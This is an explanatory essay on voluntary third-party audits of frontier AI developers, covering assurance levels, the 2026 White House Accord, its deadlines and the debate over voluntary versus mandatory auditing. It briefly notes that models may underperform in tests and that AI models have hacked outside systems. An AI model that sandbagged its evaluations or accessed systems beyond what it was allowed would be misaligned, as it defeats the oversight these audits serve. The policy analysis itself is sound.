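# Voluntary third-party auditing of AI systems: what it can and cannot achieve when participation is not compulsory

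## What a voluntary third-party audit is, and what AI companies have agreed to

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body examines the system or the company that develops it, compares what it finds with stated claims or standards, and reports a judgement. Accountants have long done this for company finances, and inspectors for food and consumer goods. The practice is still new in AI, where non-profit research groups, commercial firms and government institutes all do some of the work. They mostly rely on the developer's consent. In most cases no law compels the developer to give them access, so it can refuse, set conditions or withdraw.

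The companies concerned are frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have let outsiders test models before release, sometimes with access to non-public information. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement under which each is to engage an external auditor. People disagree about how much an audit can establish when the audited company has this much control over it, and much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of control as one.

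### Checks, tests and audits

First-party, second-party and third-party checks may examine the same things, but they differ in who carries them out. When a farmer who sells free-range eggs walks round the sheds with a checklist, that is a first-party check. If the supermarket that buys the eggs sends someone to look, that is a second-party check, since the supermarket has its own stake in the sale. A third-party check is made by an inspector from a certification body, who neither produces the eggs nor buys them.

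A developer carries out a first-party check when it tests its own model and publishes the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release and describes the model's behaviour and risks. A bank that tests a model before buying it is a second party, and an outside institute with no part in the sale is a third party. A government can be a second or a third party. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US government tests models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government is a third party when it studies those models' security risks and a second party when it is choosing software to buy.

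People in the field often use the words "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the same farm can illustrate the differences. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it has declared or promised, such as whether the hens spend as many hours outdoors as stated on the label. An evaluation is a test. A laboratory might test a sample of the farm's eggs for salmonella, and an AI tester might check whether a model will help plan a cyberattack. An audit can include both, but it also examines records, routines and people, and it ends in a judgement that others can rely on.

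The most detailed account of what an AI audit should be comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with nearly fifty authors from research institutes, universities and testing organisations. Their definition has two halves. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and it also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both halves rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". (They use "evaluation" for any analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The more common sense is the narrower one, a test of the model.)

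A company can pass one of the two halves and fail the other. It might promise very little and keep that promise, in which case verification would reveal no problem, and only comparison with an outside standard would show that the promise was too small. A company's practice can also be decent by industry standards while its published description of that practice is false.

One reason to insist on non-public information is that the product on sale may not be the riskiest thing the company has. Developers may run some systems only inside the company, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards, and a tester who has only the public product learns little about either. Models may also perform below their real ability in a test. Some of the risk lies outside the model, such as in how well the company guards its files against theft, or in who can overrule the safety staff when a launch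 date is near. A clean evaluation applies only to the model under the conditions of the test, and Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", where someone examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole.

They think publishing everything would not solve this. Some details are rightly confidential because they would help a thief or someone trying to get round the safeguards, and many of the rest need an expert to interpret them. Leaving the job to the developer also has weaknesses, because the developer may not fully understand the risks of what it has built, and it is trying to release the system quickly and hold its market position while deciding whether the system is safe enough.

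There is already some evidence that voluntary outside testing is useful. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety issues in testing before release, which the developers then addressed. These cases don't show how many problems such tests miss, or what a developer would have done about a finding that was expensive to fix.

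Audit conclusions also go out of date. A developer may change the underlying model or the software around it, and users change their habits, so a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with new reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. In a voluntary scheme, the company would have to keep agreeing to these reviews, including after an incident, when it may be least willing.

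### What "voluntary" leaves in the company's hands

A company that accepts a voluntary audit makes at least six decisions that a law might otherwise make for it.

- **Whether to have an audit.** The company can decline, or agree once and not again.
- **Who the auditor is.** It can choose among candidates, and it can reject one that has a reputation for harsh findings.
- **What the audit covers.** The subject might be one model, one kind of risk, or the whole company, including systems that it never sells.
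- **What access the auditor gets.** This means the models, documents, staff and internal data that the auditor may examine, and for how long.
- **What the public learns.** Companies often hold a redaction right, an agreed power to remove information from the published report. They may also prefer no published report.
- **What happens next.** After a bad finding the company can fix the problem, delay a release, dispute the result or carry on.

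Most of this is currently open to negotiation. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outsider who reads a favourable report therefore often cannot tell whether the auditor examined only what the company chose, or whether anyone softened negative findings before publication.

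The six decisions do not have to go together. The law requires a large listed company to have its accounts audited every year, but the company still has a say in which firm does it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that combines them differently. The framework's centrepiece is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before a model's release, but the developer would decide what to do with the results. CAISI could not block the release, and if it failed to finish by a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway.

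The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a gate binds developers only to the extent that the evaluator has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would run out of time and let models through. The institute also questions the framework's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from nothing. Because there are only about five frontier developers to examine, a government-run assessment might be quicker and more independent.

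Whether an audit is voluntary or mandatory is a weaker guide to what it can establish than it seems. A compulsory audit whose scope the company writes could easily establish less than a voluntary one in which the auditor chooses what to examine. But compulsion reliably removes the company's option to refuse, and with it some of the company's bargaining power over the other terms of the audit. An auditor that needs the company's permission has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

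### Four grades of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that readers learn little from a statement that a company "passed an audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels run from limited assurance at AAL-1 to assurance fit for a treaty at AAL-4, and at each higher level the auditor has itself checked a larger share of the evidence.

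At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements, and considers risk across the whole company. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

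Suppose a developer states that it tested the final version of a model for dangerous biological knowledge and found none. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the developer's write-up and repeat some of the tests on a copy that the developer supplies. An auditor higher up would want the original logs, interviews with the people who ran the tests, and evidence that the model they tested is the one now on sale. An auditor at the top would have to satisfy itself that nobody forged the logs and that the developer isn't running a second, untested model. The checks at the top are meant to detect lies, and they cost far more than the checks at the bottom, which can catch honest mistakes.

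Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access at higher levels, including to model internals, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. Higher levels also take more time and money, because the auditor confirms more claims directly and looks for subtler errors. They suggest ways to make deep access tolerable for the company, such as letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

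They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilot projects to make them feasible.

They also describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so the minimum they recommend for all frontier AI companies was, in January 2026, the best that anyone had achieved. Most outside assessments fell short of it because they relied on public information and publicly available products. By their account, even a good audit at that time depended heavily on the company's honesty about what it handed over, though practice may have changed since then.

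The scale is a proposal, and no authority applies it. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, or for UL Solutions, an established product-testing company, and these organisations would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they think the world needs. It gives little reason to doubt the ranking, which follows from the fact that evidence is weaker when someone with something to hide selected it.

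The ranking's most important implication for voluntary audits is that the company, by choosing how much access to grant, limits the level an audit can reach. Even the most careful auditor cannot go much above that limit, though a careless one can fall below it.

### The promises before the Accord

AI companies had made other commitments before the Accord. Seven made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". They included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to explain how, if at all, outsiders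 take part in assessing those risks. Neither text included a promise to have an auditor examine the company's own safety controls.

### What the Accord contains

The Accord does contain one. President Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX, the name used in later government statements) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with the signatures on one of the pages. The name comes from an executive order issued the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

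Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, under which each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits.

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and after deployment. The listed areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
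2. An internal team with the power to ensure that these controls, and the associated monitoring and detection, are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which carries out its own assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, to which the control teams and both sets of auditors, internal and external, report. It ensures that the company fixes what they find.

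Three of these layers are inside the company. Checks by the internal team and the board committee are first-party checks, however good they are, so only the third layer can count as outside scrutiny under the Accord.

Under that layer, the auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. Accountants who examine a firm's internal controls commonly ask both whether the controls are adequately designed and whether they work in practice. The Accord's clause covers only the second question. If a company monitors for three kinds of dangerous behaviour when it should monitor for ten, an auditor could truthfully report that all three monitors work. The clause also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so the work could go to an organisation that mainly tests models and has little experience of examining companies.

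Other descriptions of the auditor's job are wider than the text the executives signed. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), describes the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would mean auditing the models as well as the controls around them. In December the White House spoke of an auditor to "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the broader question of whether the models are safe. An auditor could accept any one of these three jobs and reasonably decline the other two.

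The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that neither the signatories nor the White House had announced a means of enforcement. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." He also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, even though six companies promised that same day to let outsiders examine their controls. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but gave no names.

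The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but none of them committed to supporting a bill. They said they were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start and not the only thing they would ever do.

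### The dates agreed in December

The Accord set no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House then published. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
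| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is softer than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House wording, under which the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee met in March would therefore have missed a target without necessarily breaking the commitment.

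The order of events is also a little strange. Each company is due to have an auditor by the end of December, up to a month before the minimum standards have to exist. Those standards are internal, so the companies will presumably write the standards they are audited against. The board committee may review compliance only weeks after the auditor signs a contract, and could well meet before the auditor has anything to report. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check. By early January, anyone can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name.

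The timetable guarantees little more than that companies will name an auditor. As Stan points out, it sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December has met the deadline, even if the first assessment takes two years. The published dates also don't include a second audit.

The Accord clearly addresses the first of the six decisions that a voluntary scheme leaves to the company, but barely addresses the other five. It calls for an independent auditor, but its four layers contain no test of independence and no list of approved firms. The audit covers the company's controls as the company designed them. The four layers specify no minimum access, so an audit could reach AAL-2 or fall short of AAL-1 and still satisfy the clause. Their stated purpose is to give confidence to customers and the public as well as to the companies, yet the only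 recipient they name for the auditor's reports is the board committee. That committee must also see that the company fixes any problems, but the layers set no time limit and don't require an outsider to confirm the fixes.

Some of these gaps may close, since the companies could use their regular meetings to agree on a common scope or report format. Under the text, a company can commission either a demanding audit or a limited one, and for now outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

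## Three views of what voluntary auditing can achieve

A company that can choose between a demanding audit and a limited one needs a reason to choose the demanding one. Optimists think that concern for its reputation and pressure from customers, insurers and investors give it that reason. Critics think it has stronger reasons to choose the limited audit, and that it can then use a favourable report to reassure the public and delay regulation. Others, including many audit designers, agree with the critics that voluntary audits are not enough in the long run, but doubt that a law could require anything useful until someone has developed the methods and trained the auditors.

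### The case that voluntary audits are enough

The White House's case for the Accord rests mostly on trust in the companies. President Trump said they "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). From the companies' side, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

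On its own, this is a weak argument for audits, because a company that already polices itself well because it knows it must has little need for an outside auditor. The economic argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on executives' motives. It requires only that someone with money at stake ask for an audit and take their business elsewhere if there isn't one.

Large customers are the most obvious source of demand for voluntary audits. A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model usually lacks the expertise to examine it. Brundage and colleagues point out that one credible audit could spare many buyers from each doing their own investigation, and that a developer with a good audit could win contracts from a rival without one. If something went wrong and a buyer was accused of negligence, it could also show that it had relied on a recognised independent assessment. This would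 be useful because there is no settled standard of reasonable care for deploying these systems.

Insurers might push developers harder than customers do to accept audits. They find AI risks difficult to price because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, and some have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. With data from audits, an insurer could sell cover to the developer and offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Those businesses would then have a financial reason to ask their supplier to be audited, even if they had no interest in AI safety.

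Investors have their own reasons to want AI developers audited. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that firms investing billions of dollars would want to know about hidden risks. The pressure on a developer to be audited could grow once it sells shares to the public. If an AI failure then caused a large fall in the share price, shareholders might sue the company, or the financial regulator might take action against it, for having had no auditor.

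Companies also have a reputation to protect, and they partly share it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, explaining the Accord, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. One company's accident can damage that confidence for all of them, so each has some reason to want its rivals audited. Once several companies have been audited, outsiders may also assume the worst about those that refuse, as a well-known economic model of disclosure predicts.

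The other half of the case for voluntary auditing is that law changes slowly. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, writes in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that "technology evolves faster than legislation." Its example is AI agents that act on a user's behalf, which raise questions about responsibility faster than legal standards can form. A voluntary scheme could in principle change its methods every few months, whereas a statute that specified today's methods might keep companies following them long after they had stopped being useful.

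Industry groups made this argument well before the Accord. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, many trade bodies opposed compulsory audits, and NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records their reasons. TechNet's members thought mandating independent auditing was premature. The Developers Alliance wrote that accountability measures "should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed", and the Business Roundtable also preferred self-assessment. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for at least some issues, including testing before deployment.

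Several of these comments go further than defending voluntary audits, because they favour self-assessment, which involves no third party. By that measure, the six signatories of the Accord made a concession in 2026 when they agreed to let an outsider assess their controls. The earlier objection about cost also now has much less force for frontier developers. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is a serious expense for a small software firm, but it would hardly matter to OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding when the Accord was signed.

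The objection that the methods are immature has held up better. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". While the law was still a bill, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, told legislators that companies could not comply with such standards because none yet existed for frontier AI. It said there was also no licensing system for auditors and no agreed method.

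NetChoice also objected that the duties an auditor would have to check were vague. The bill prohibited deployment that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but did not say whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was reasonable. NetChoice argued that certifying compliance with an undefined term would be "theater". It added that companies faced penalties of up to three million dollars, and that spending on compliance would leave them less money for safety research. It suggested that Illinois first study whether standards and competent auditors could exist, and impose the duty only once they did.

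This argument also counts against voluntary audits, because if nobody knows how to audit a frontier developer, a voluntary audit is as uninformative as a compulsory one. The best reply is that a company and an auditor who are free to negotiate can choose a narrow question that present methods can answer, then choose a better one the next year. A statute enforced by fines allows less flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes the practice similarly in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which says developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

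### The case that they protect the company

That sentence also lets the developer decide when an outsider looks and how deeply, which critics dislike. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the Illinois bill, made the common complaint in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework". He wanted the law to have an independent auditor check whether they "in fact adhere to their safety commitments". Governor JB Pritzker explained his support for the bill by saying, "As AI systems impact people's lives, we need safeguards in place," according to the magazine Governing.

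Most of these critics object to the company's power to refuse or shape audits, not to audits themselves. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three American advocacy groups, jointly objected to any regime that "hinges on voluntary compliance" or hands important parts of the process to industry. The trade union federation AFL-CIO told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were insufficient. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) likewise called an earlier set of promises about deceptive election content "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight".

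The objection rests on a different view of the market, in which customers usually can't tell a demanding audit from a limited one, so a company gets much of the commercial benefit from a cheap, lenient audit. The commenter Farley told NTIA that market incentives probably favour "lax audits if there is any market effect at all". On this view, pressure from customers and insurers might still increase the number of audits without improving their quality. Auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them would make this worse.

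Defenders of voluntary audits also count it as a benefit that a company can use a favourable report to show a court it relied on an independent assessment. Critics object that the report protects the company on terms the company chose. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, although they want many more audits. They warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which would "make things worse from almost all stakeholders' perspectives".

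The argument from competition is harder to answer because it would hold even if every audit were honest and thorough. Suppose an auditor tells a developer that its new model is too dangerous to release. If the developer waits, it alone bears the losses from the delay, and it may expect its rivals to release something equally dangerous anyway. The developer needs some assurance that its competitors face the same constraint. Better information will not help, because the developer already knows about the risk. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the harms of AI would take legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers.

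This reasoning implies that the law should do more than require developers to hire an auditor. Someone outside the company would have to write the safety standard, an independent body would have to audit each model against it before release, and a regulator would need the power to stop the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to report incidents after release, to reveal problems the audit missed. By this reasoning, the proposed federal framework is compulsory but insufficient, because CAISI would test every model but could not block any.

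Two objections to such a regime deserve an answer. The first is that large companies may welcome expensive rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Applying the rules only to the ten or so biggest developers would reduce that danger, but could miss a smaller company that builds something dangerous. The second is NetChoice's point that auditing standards are missing. Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that this is partly because no law requires audits. Developers have little reason to pay for difficult research into auditing while they can release models without it, and they would have much more reason if a release depended on the results.

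Voluntary audits may also delay legislation. Basu describes the Accord as formalising self-regulation "as Washington's response" to a run of AI safety failures. Opponents of a new bill can now argue that a response already exists and deserves time to work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems. Such consequences, he said, "are only going to get greater" as models improve. If that is right, a few years' delay would do more harm in AI than in a slower field. It is difficult to test whether the Accord delays legislation, though, because nobody can observe what Congress would have passed without it.

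### The case that they prepare the ground for law

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. He told Kahn that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules." In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. AVERI and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* the same day.

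AVERI aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal", Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. At launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for fourteen staff over two years. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that is writing standards for AI and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them. Some current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, have also donated.

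Brundage thinks people can agree on auditing without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Independent laboratories already test vacuum cleaner batteries for fire risk, and people who regard AI as an ordinary technology can want similar testing for it, while those who think AI could kill everyone have a stronger reason to want it. But support alone doesn't make auditing possible, and much of AVERI's programme consists of practical work that a law couldn't accomplish by itself.

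Some of that work develops auditing methods. AVERI staff helped to write AEF-1, the first standard from a coalition of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" detailed enough to settle when a company should show an auditor how it trained a model, whether that conversation must take place in the company's offices, and whether the auditor should use a company laptop so that the information stays behind the company's own security. His colleague Sean McGregor has built a tool, BenchRisk, that rates the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and report how good they were without revealing their contents.

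Auditors are also scarce, and the companies they would audit can hire them away with better offers. Brundage suggests mixed teams that might include people from an accounting or audit firm, a cybersecurity firm and an AI safety non-profit, and perhaps an academic. Brundage and colleagues propose formal accreditation, with extra training for university researchers who have the technical skill but no auditing experience.

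Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access and disclosure as "soft law", meaning practices that people come to expect although no court enforces them. These norms help determine "what more formal, future oversight can realistically demand". If several companies have already let auditors read internal safety documents without harm to their business, a legislator can require the same of everyone, and a company that calls it impossible will be hard to believe.

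They eventually want audits to be required by law because they doubt that market pressure will reach every developer. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for instance, does not prioritize selling to businesses, so it has few customers who could insist on an audit. Other developers may gain in the short term by cutting corners. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they are at a disadvantage and the public is still exposed to risks from the careless ones.

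Their preferred route would begin with public bodies refusing to buy unaudited AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would create steady demand for auditors without requiring the whole industry to be audited. A statute could later require audits of every developer above some threshold. Private organisations would still do the audits, but a body with government backing would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of company accounts.

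This is much less than supporters of compulsory pre-release audits want. Brundage writes that government approval before deployment "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". Under the kind of law he favours, a developer would have to submit to an audit, and the findings would carry weight with customers, courts and regulators, but the developer wouldn't usually need permission to release a model. Someone persuaded by the argument from competition will think that permission is the most important requirement and that this law omits it.

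Treating voluntary audits as preparation for regulation also has a weakness, because the preparation can go on indefinitely. Auditing methods will always be immature by some standard, so opponents of regulation can keep asking for more time. Companies and auditors may also form poor habits. If they get used to shallow access while audits are voluntary, it will become the norm through "soft law", and legislators will find it harder to require more.

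One remedy is to pass the law first but delay its start date, so that the preparation has a deadline. Illinois has done roughly that. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the resulting accountability "real, if modest". It calls on auditors to improve their methods, Illinois to issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and other states to go further by setting standards for the safety frameworks themselves.

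### Where defenders and preparers agree

People who think voluntary audits are enough and people who see them as preparation would give much the same advice for the next year or two. Both want large buyers and insurers to ask for audits. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein discuss insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to spread auditing. Both groups also prefer private auditors to a large government inspectorate and think a badly designed mandate could produce worthless paperwork.

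Some organisations belong in both camps. BBB National Programs supports independent industry self-regulation, arguing that law is slow. But it also observes that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when they judge whether a company behaved reasonably, which is close to Brundage's account of soft law. The signatories of the Accord are also hard to place, since they did not rule out legislation. Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

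The disagreement is over developers that refuse an audit despite all the commercial arguments for it, or agree to one but give the auditor very little access. Someone who thinks voluntary audits are enough has to believe that such developers will be rare or will suffer commercially. Brundage would eventually compel them to cooperate.

### The factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give innovation or state power, but much of it is about facts.

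- **Who takes part?** If the developers that pose the greatest risk stay out and lose nothing by it, the market argument fails where it matters most.
- **What do auditors see, and what may they publish?** Customers and insurers can reward a good audit only if they can tell it from a poor one.
- **Does an auditor that the company has chosen and paid still report bad news?** Critics expect lax audits, while the others think that accreditation, professional standards or an auditor's need for a good name can prevent them.
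- **What happens after a bad finding or a broken promise?** The argument from competition predicts that a developer will often carry on if fixing the problem means falling behind.
- **Can voluntary audits reach military AI?** Commercial pressure may be weak where the main customer is a defence ministry and much of the evidence is secret.
- **Can states that distrust each other rely on checks that either may refuse?** AVERI and its collaborators hope that audits will one day be good enough to support a treaty.
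- **Does voluntary practice lead to binding rules, or postpone them?** Those who see voluntary audits as preparation need the first answer to be true, and need it to happen before the habits of weak access set.

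## Which companies take part and which stay out

An economic theory called unravelling suggests why market pressure might lead even a company with a poor safety record to agree to an audit that no law requires. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers can push nearly all of them to do so by assuming the worst of those who don't. Sellers of good products disclose their quality so that buyers don't mistake them for bad sellers, and each disclosure makes buyers more suspicious of the sellers who stay silent.

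### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each company knows its own score, and an honest audit would reveal it to everyone. Buyers know the five scores but not which company has which, so they value every unaudited company at the average score of the unaudited companies.

Suppose five companies have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and audits are free. If none is audited, buyers value each at the average, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 therefore get audited, and buyers value them at their true scores. The remaining three average 30, so the company with 50 now gains from an audit too. The last two then average 20, so the company with 30 also gets one. Only the company with 10 remains unaudited, and buyers can work out its score even though no law requires an audit and the company has disclosed nothing.

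Audits cost money, though, and Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that such a cost can keep some companies from disclosing their quality. Suppose an audit costs a company the equivalent of 25 points. When buyers value every company at 50, only a company that scores above 75 gains from an audit, so only the company with 90 pays for one. The remaining four average 40, which lowers the threshold to 65, so the company with 70 pays for an audit too. The other three average 30, which lowers the threshold to 55. The company with 50 is below that, so the process stops. Buyers value all three unaudited companies at 30, which is 20 points more than the worst of them deserves.

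Now suppose that half the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. A difference in scores is then worth only half as much to buyers. The company that scores 90 is 40 points better than the average, but buyers will pay only 20 points more for its model, and the audit still costs 25. So no company gets audited, not even the safest.

All three cases follow from one condition. A company with score *s* gains from an audit when

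*b*(*s* − *m*) > *c*

where *m* is the average score of the silent companies, *b* is the share of the harm that buyers bear, and *c* is the cost of the audit.

The argument can also fail when a company may have an innocent reason for staying silent. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied the case of investors who can't tell whether a company's managers are hiding information or have none. Suppose the example also includes five more companies with the same five scores, but these can't get an audit because no auditor is free to take them on. Audits again cost nothing. Of the companies that can be audited, those with 90, 70 and 50 still come forward. Those with 30 and 10 do better by staying silent, because the silent group now includes some good companies and averages about 41.

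For a frontier developer, the auditor's fee is a small part of *c*. The larger parts are staff time, a possible release delay, the chance that secrets leak, and a bad report that someone could later use in court. The value of *b* depends on the kind of harm. A hospital that buys a model cares a great deal whether it gives false medical information, but would bear only a tiny part of the damage if a stranger used the same model to help make a biological weapon. Market pressure should therefore produce audits of reliability well before audits of catastrophic risk, the kind of risk that most worries advocates of auditing.

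Policy can change these numbers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, when buying AI, require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that had to pay claims from third parties would care about harm that customers ignore, and so would have a reason to charge an unaudited developer more.

### Who has signed what

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where six other companies agreed to the Accord, but neither signed it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, also attended without signing, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

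Mark Zuckerberg came up with the agreement after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and circulated the draft himself. Jensen Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". A text written for the whole industry has to be easy to sign, so outsiders can learn little about which companies are safer from who signed. The signatures also differ from the disclosures in the economists' argument, because a company that promises to hire an auditor doesn't reveal a score by doing so.

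The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI drew a different set of companies. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it chose its own method.

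The Commission lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets the law on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories overstates how many companies it affects. Meta refused to sign. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta said the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

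| Developer | White House commitments, 2023–24 | EU Code | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not on the list | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | One chapter of three | Signed |
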